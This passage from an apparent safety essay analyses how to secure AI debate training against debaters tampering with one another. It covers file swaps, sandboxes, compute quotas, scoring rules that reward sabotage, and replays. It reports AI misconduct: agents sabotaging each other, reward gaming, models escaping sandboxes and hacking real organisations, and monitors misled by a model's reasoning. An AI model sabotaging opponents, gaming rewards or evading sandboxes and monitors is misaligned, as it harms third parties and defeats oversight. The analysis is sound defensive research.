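The label helps only if the judge acts on it, and AI judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite the instruction. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes a version that also treats words in ordinary quotation marks as unverified, so a debater gains nothing by leaving out the tags. Deleting unverified passages before the judge reads them would be stricter, but an honest debater that miscopied one word would lose its evidence.

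Requiring quotations to match exactly protects the judge from false ones, but it doesn't help a critic whose copy of the file has been altered. Suppose the proposer has swapped the critic's copy of the weather program for a repaired one. If the checking program compares quotations with the untouched original, any line that the critic quotes from the repaired part will fail to match. An investigator could trace the mismatch to the swap, but a judge who followed the usual instruction would distrust the critic. And if the critic found nothing wrong with the repaired copy, it might not quote anything.

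A safer design would give both sides read-only access to one stored file. Each turn would include a hash of the file the debater read, so the judge's software could detect a swapped file even if the critic never quoted the altered line. This design is an inference from refereed computation, and the published debates do not use it.

The transcript needs similar protection. Khan and colleagues' system shows each debater a copy with its own arguments first, so the participants read the same exchange in different orders. If only the debate program can add to the master transcript, and it builds every copy from that master, an operator can later compare what one side sent with what the other received. This safeguard is also an inference, since the paper describes how the arguments are ordered but not how they are secured.

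Limiting judges' access to the evidence has drawbacks. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, explained that his team had to block judges' internet access because the stories were online, a restriction he did not want in real use. He also pointed out that in a long enough debate the two sides end up quoting the whole story, so the judge can read it and ignore the argument. The instructions for AI debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) cap the total length of quotations, but this also limits what the honest side can show. When Khan and colleagues' human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the usual cause was a weak case from the honest debater, often because of poorly chosen quotations.

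### Separate machines and fixed weights

The three agents that sabotaged one another over a backend could all change the same server. CodeClash removes that route to sabotage by giving each side its own machine while the models edit their programs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out stricter rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models on hacking tasks. Each test runs in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox. The testers must verify this setup before every evaluation. They should also ask the model to look for ways out of the sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should do this under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

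Anthropic now also blocks all outgoing traffic from its own computing clusters by default and requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It has retired some services that different systems shared.

These measures mainly protect outsiders and the company from a model. Protecting two debaters from each other would take more, though this is again an inference. A neutral program would have to carry every message between the two machines, and neither debater could be allowed to write to anything else the other reads. Any shared service both could write to would undo the separation, even if each side's files stayed private.

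An operator could record a hash of the weights before the match and check it each time the model loads, but no published debate system appears to report doing this. Reading a one-terabyte file at 10 gigabytes per second takes 100 seconds, which is a short delay for a long session but would be slow to repeat before every short match. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the hash was recorded, so it would not reveal corrupted training. Because the weights change legitimately at every training update, the operator also has to trust the program that records each new hash.

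Strict separation rules out some of debate's tools. Debaters on sealed machines cannot read each other's activations, so lies are harder to discover. Cross-examination is still possible, but the neutral program has to store and run the earlier copies of the debaters, because neither debater can have access to them. An honest debater without internet access also can't fetch a scientific paper that would prove its point. A saved, read-only library would restore some of that ability, but only for the papers it contains.

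In much self-play, one network plays both roles. Even perfect separation of machines would then leave the two sides connected, because altering a single weights file would affect both debaters.

### Clocks and computing quotas

Debate experiments usually limit how many words debaters can use. Khan and colleagues capped each argument at 150 words and the whole transcript at 900, because AI judges favoured longer arguments even when those arguments were worse. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to use no more than 100 words in each of three turns.

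Arguments of equal length can take very different amounts of computation to produce. In Khan and colleagues' main experiments, a debater drafted each argument 16 times and another model picked the most persuasive draft. Debaters became more persuasive as the number of drafts rose, up to about 16. An opponent that left the honest side with enough computing power for only one draft would therefore weaken it, but the judge would still see two arguments of about 100 words.

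A quota should reserve processors, memory and model calls for each side, because a shared pool with only an overall limit would let one side use up the other's portion. Each side also needs its own clock, as in the blockchain protocols, and the clock should stop when the operator detects a fault in that side's machine.

Reserved capacity is expensive if the debaters take turns, because the operator pays for two machines while only one works at a time. Khan et al. and Carro et al. have both debaters write at the same time, using only the transcript of earlier rounds, which would reduce the waste. Equal quotas may also be unfair when refuting a claim takes more work than making it. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate, for example, allows the honest estimator more computing power than the prover.

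### Protecting what each side learns

Irving and colleagues' proposal to treat an opponent's activations as constants adds little overhead, but it blocks only one way for one side to influence the other's learning. Developers also have to make sure that the training software follows such rules. Anthropic discovered that misconfigurations in its software had caused a fraction of its runs to train on a model's private reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its thinking.

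Screening the training material covers more routes. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. The screening still missed some flawed environments, and human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. These defects were accidental. A deliberately corrupted environment would probably be harder to spot, because its maker would want it to look normal.

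A developer that notices the damage in time can go back to an earlier version of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. A developer could restore a tampered debater in the same way, but only if it knew roughly when the tampering began and had kept a version from before then.

Varied opponents protect a critic in a different way, by limiting how far any one of them can shape its weaknesses. If a critic trains against 20 proposers equally often, each supplies only 5% of its matches. However, each added opponent needs extra training, as in Czempin and Gleave's experiments.

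Training on flawed rewards can also lead a model to misbehave outside the original task. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Anthropic's production models did not go that far in the same cybersecurity simulations. By inference, a debate that rewards a model for crashing its opponent would be another environment where models could cheat.

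### How to score a crashed match

Suppose a debater wins 40% of fair debates, gaining 1 point for a win and losing 1 for a defeat. Its expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. It can also attempt sabotage, which crashes the opponent 30% of the time and otherwise changes nothing.

Under a forfeit rule, each crash counts as a win, so the expected score becomes

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = +0.16.

A debater that usually loses now comes out ahead. If the operator instead voids crashed matches and scores them as zero, the result is

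0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.14.

That is still better than −0.2, because voiding cancels matches that the saboteur would probably have lost. The same rule would lower the score of a debater that wins 60% of the time by playing fairly from +0.2 to +0.14. Only the side that expects to lose therefore has an incentive to get matches voided, but in a debate that works as intended, that is the dishonest side.

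If the operator restores the opponent and replays the match to the end, every match has a fair result. The expected score returns to −0.2, so the saboteur gains nothing.

Penalties are a weaker deterrent when detection is rare. Suppose that 30% of attempts still crash the opponent, 10% are detected and have no other effect, and 60% do nothing. A detected saboteur pays a penalty P instead of receiving a match result. Under the forfeit rule, its expected score is

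0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.2) − 0.1 × P = 0.18 − 0.1P.

This falls below −0.2 only if P is greater than 3.8, nearly four times the cost of an ordinary defeat.

| Treatment of a crashed match | Expected score with sabotage, no detection | Penalty needed if 10% of attempts are detected |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeit | +0.16 | More than 3.8 |
| Void | −0.14 | More than 0.8 |
| Completed replay | −0.20 | More than 0.2 |

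With voiding or replays, scoring a detected attempt as an ordinary defeat would be enough to deter sabotage in this example.

The replay also has to resume from a point saved just before the crash. A clever saboteur would attack only in the 60% of matches that it was about to lose. If each crash led to a fresh match, it would get another 40% chance of winning, and its expected score would rise from −0.2 to about −0.02. Resuming from the saved point would leave it in the same losing position and keep its expected score at −0.2. The operator therefore has to keep saving the transcript and the state of both debaters, which takes storage and time.

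Limiting replays restores some of the incentive to sabotage. If the operator allowed one replay and then declared a forfeit, a saboteur that attacked in both matches would crash both 9% of the time, and its expected score would be about −0.09. Some forfeits are unavoidable, because a program that never finishes would otherwise block the contest. A fairer rule would declare a forfeit only after a side had failed on a clean machine that its opponent could not reach.

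These percentages are invented. Nobody has published measurements of how often one debater can crash another, so the example shows the direction of each rule's effect but not how much sabotage to expect.

### Test environments that reached the internet

Isolation failed repeatedly in 2026, though the best-documented cases involved models working alone. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained access to three organisations' real systems.

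The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets, in environments that an outside partner had built. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment. Neither company noticed until Anthropic began its review in July. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs as they happened would have helped. A month later, it acknowledged relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

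In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the review had missed. The AI agents that ran the first search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious.

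Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Sabotage that occurred as rarely in a debate training run would be just as hard to find by sampling.

The models differed in how they handled signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept explaining the evidence away and published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

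Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and that biased reasoning and recklessness were also problems. This suggests that if a debater is told its opponent's files are out of reach and then finds them open, it might decide that changing them is part of the game. Anthropic now advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid making claims about the environment that they haven't checked.

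It also advises them to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task often looks for another way to complete it. A debater assigned a false answer often has no honest way to win, so debate schemes that assign positions may regularly create the conditions that Anthropic warns about. Letting both debaters choose their answers, as in the original form of debate, would relieve some of the pressure to win by other means.

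None of the four Anthropic incidents involved opponent tampering, since each run contained a single Claude model and no opponent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. In that incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated through a shared service, and some tried to replace the program that the test had set them against.

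Other checks found less. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic examined its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach outside resources, though models had exploited several misconfigurations without compromising anything outside.

Newer models may also try to escape their sandboxes less often. In simulated coding jobs designed to tempt models to cross a sandbox boundary, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to cross it in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact ranking, because the results depend on how its automated tester ran the scenarios. The simulations also didn't include an opponent that models would be rewarded for defeating.

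### What is still detectable when messages must pass

Debaters cannot be perfectly isolated from each other, because they have to exchange messages and any message can influence its reader, as those from Ju and colleagues' intruder did. Holland and colleagues showed that even truthful messages can carry a hidden signal. Their check for a persistent drift in the reported probabilities requires extra work from the judge, and they claim only that it limits that one strategy, not that it guarantees the transcript leaks nothing.

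But this objection shows only that isolation cannot prevent persuasion. It gives no reason to let a debater swap files or stall processes as well. If all permitted influence passes through one recorded channel, an operator can look for effects that the messages do not explain.

A narrow channel makes that search easier. With GPT-Red's fixed insertion points, the operator knows exactly which text the attacker supplied and where it went. In a debate, the system could reject a message that was too long, came out of turn or referred to a file by the wrong hash.

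Replays can test what caused a model's decision. In its investigation, Anthropic restarted a model at a chosen point in a transcript, edited the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the weather dispute, an operator could return the critic to the point before it conceded and give it the original program on a clean machine. If the critic then found the below-zero bug, something might have interfered with the first match.

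One such difference would prove little, because models do not always give the same answer twice. If the critic finds the bug in 90% of clean replays, it would miss it about one time in ten without any interference. If the matches were independent, five misses in a row would happen by chance only once in 100,000 times, so repeated misses are much stronger evidence than a single one.

A replay with the same critic cannot reveal corrupted training, because the critic still has the same weakness. Detecting it requires an independent rerun with a critic trained on different data. The table compares the three checks on the weather program. Its entries are inferred from how the checks work, since no published experiment has tested them against a debater that tampers.

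| Problem | Record of a narrow channel | Same critic on a clean machine | Critic with different training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped file | Shows a mismatch if the system records hashes | Should find the bug | Should find the bug |
| Altered testing tool | Shows nothing unusual | Should find the bug | Should find the bug |
| Stalled test | Shows a missing reply but not the cause | Should find the bug | Should find the bug |
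| Corrupted training | Shows nothing unusual | Misses the bug again | Should find the bug if its own data are sound |
| Misleading argument | Shows the argument | May fall for it again | May resist it |

Rerunning every match would at least double the computing cost. An operator could save money by replaying all the matches that crashed or timed out and a random sample of the rest.

Rerunning only the judge takes less compute, but it doesn't protect against a tampered transcript. More judges may correct one another's mistakes in reading a transcript, but if someone altered it before any of them saw it, they would all be judging the same false record. Khan and colleagues raised an AI judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points by taking the majority of three votes, and further votes added nothing. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of human judges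 from 45.8% to 65.3%, while no method of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy.

Whoever reviews a suspicious match also has to decide how much of the suspected model's reasoning to read. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's incident, however, the monitor needed the reasoning, where the model had written down the harm it was causing, and did not flag the actions alone. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, using roughly twice the compute.
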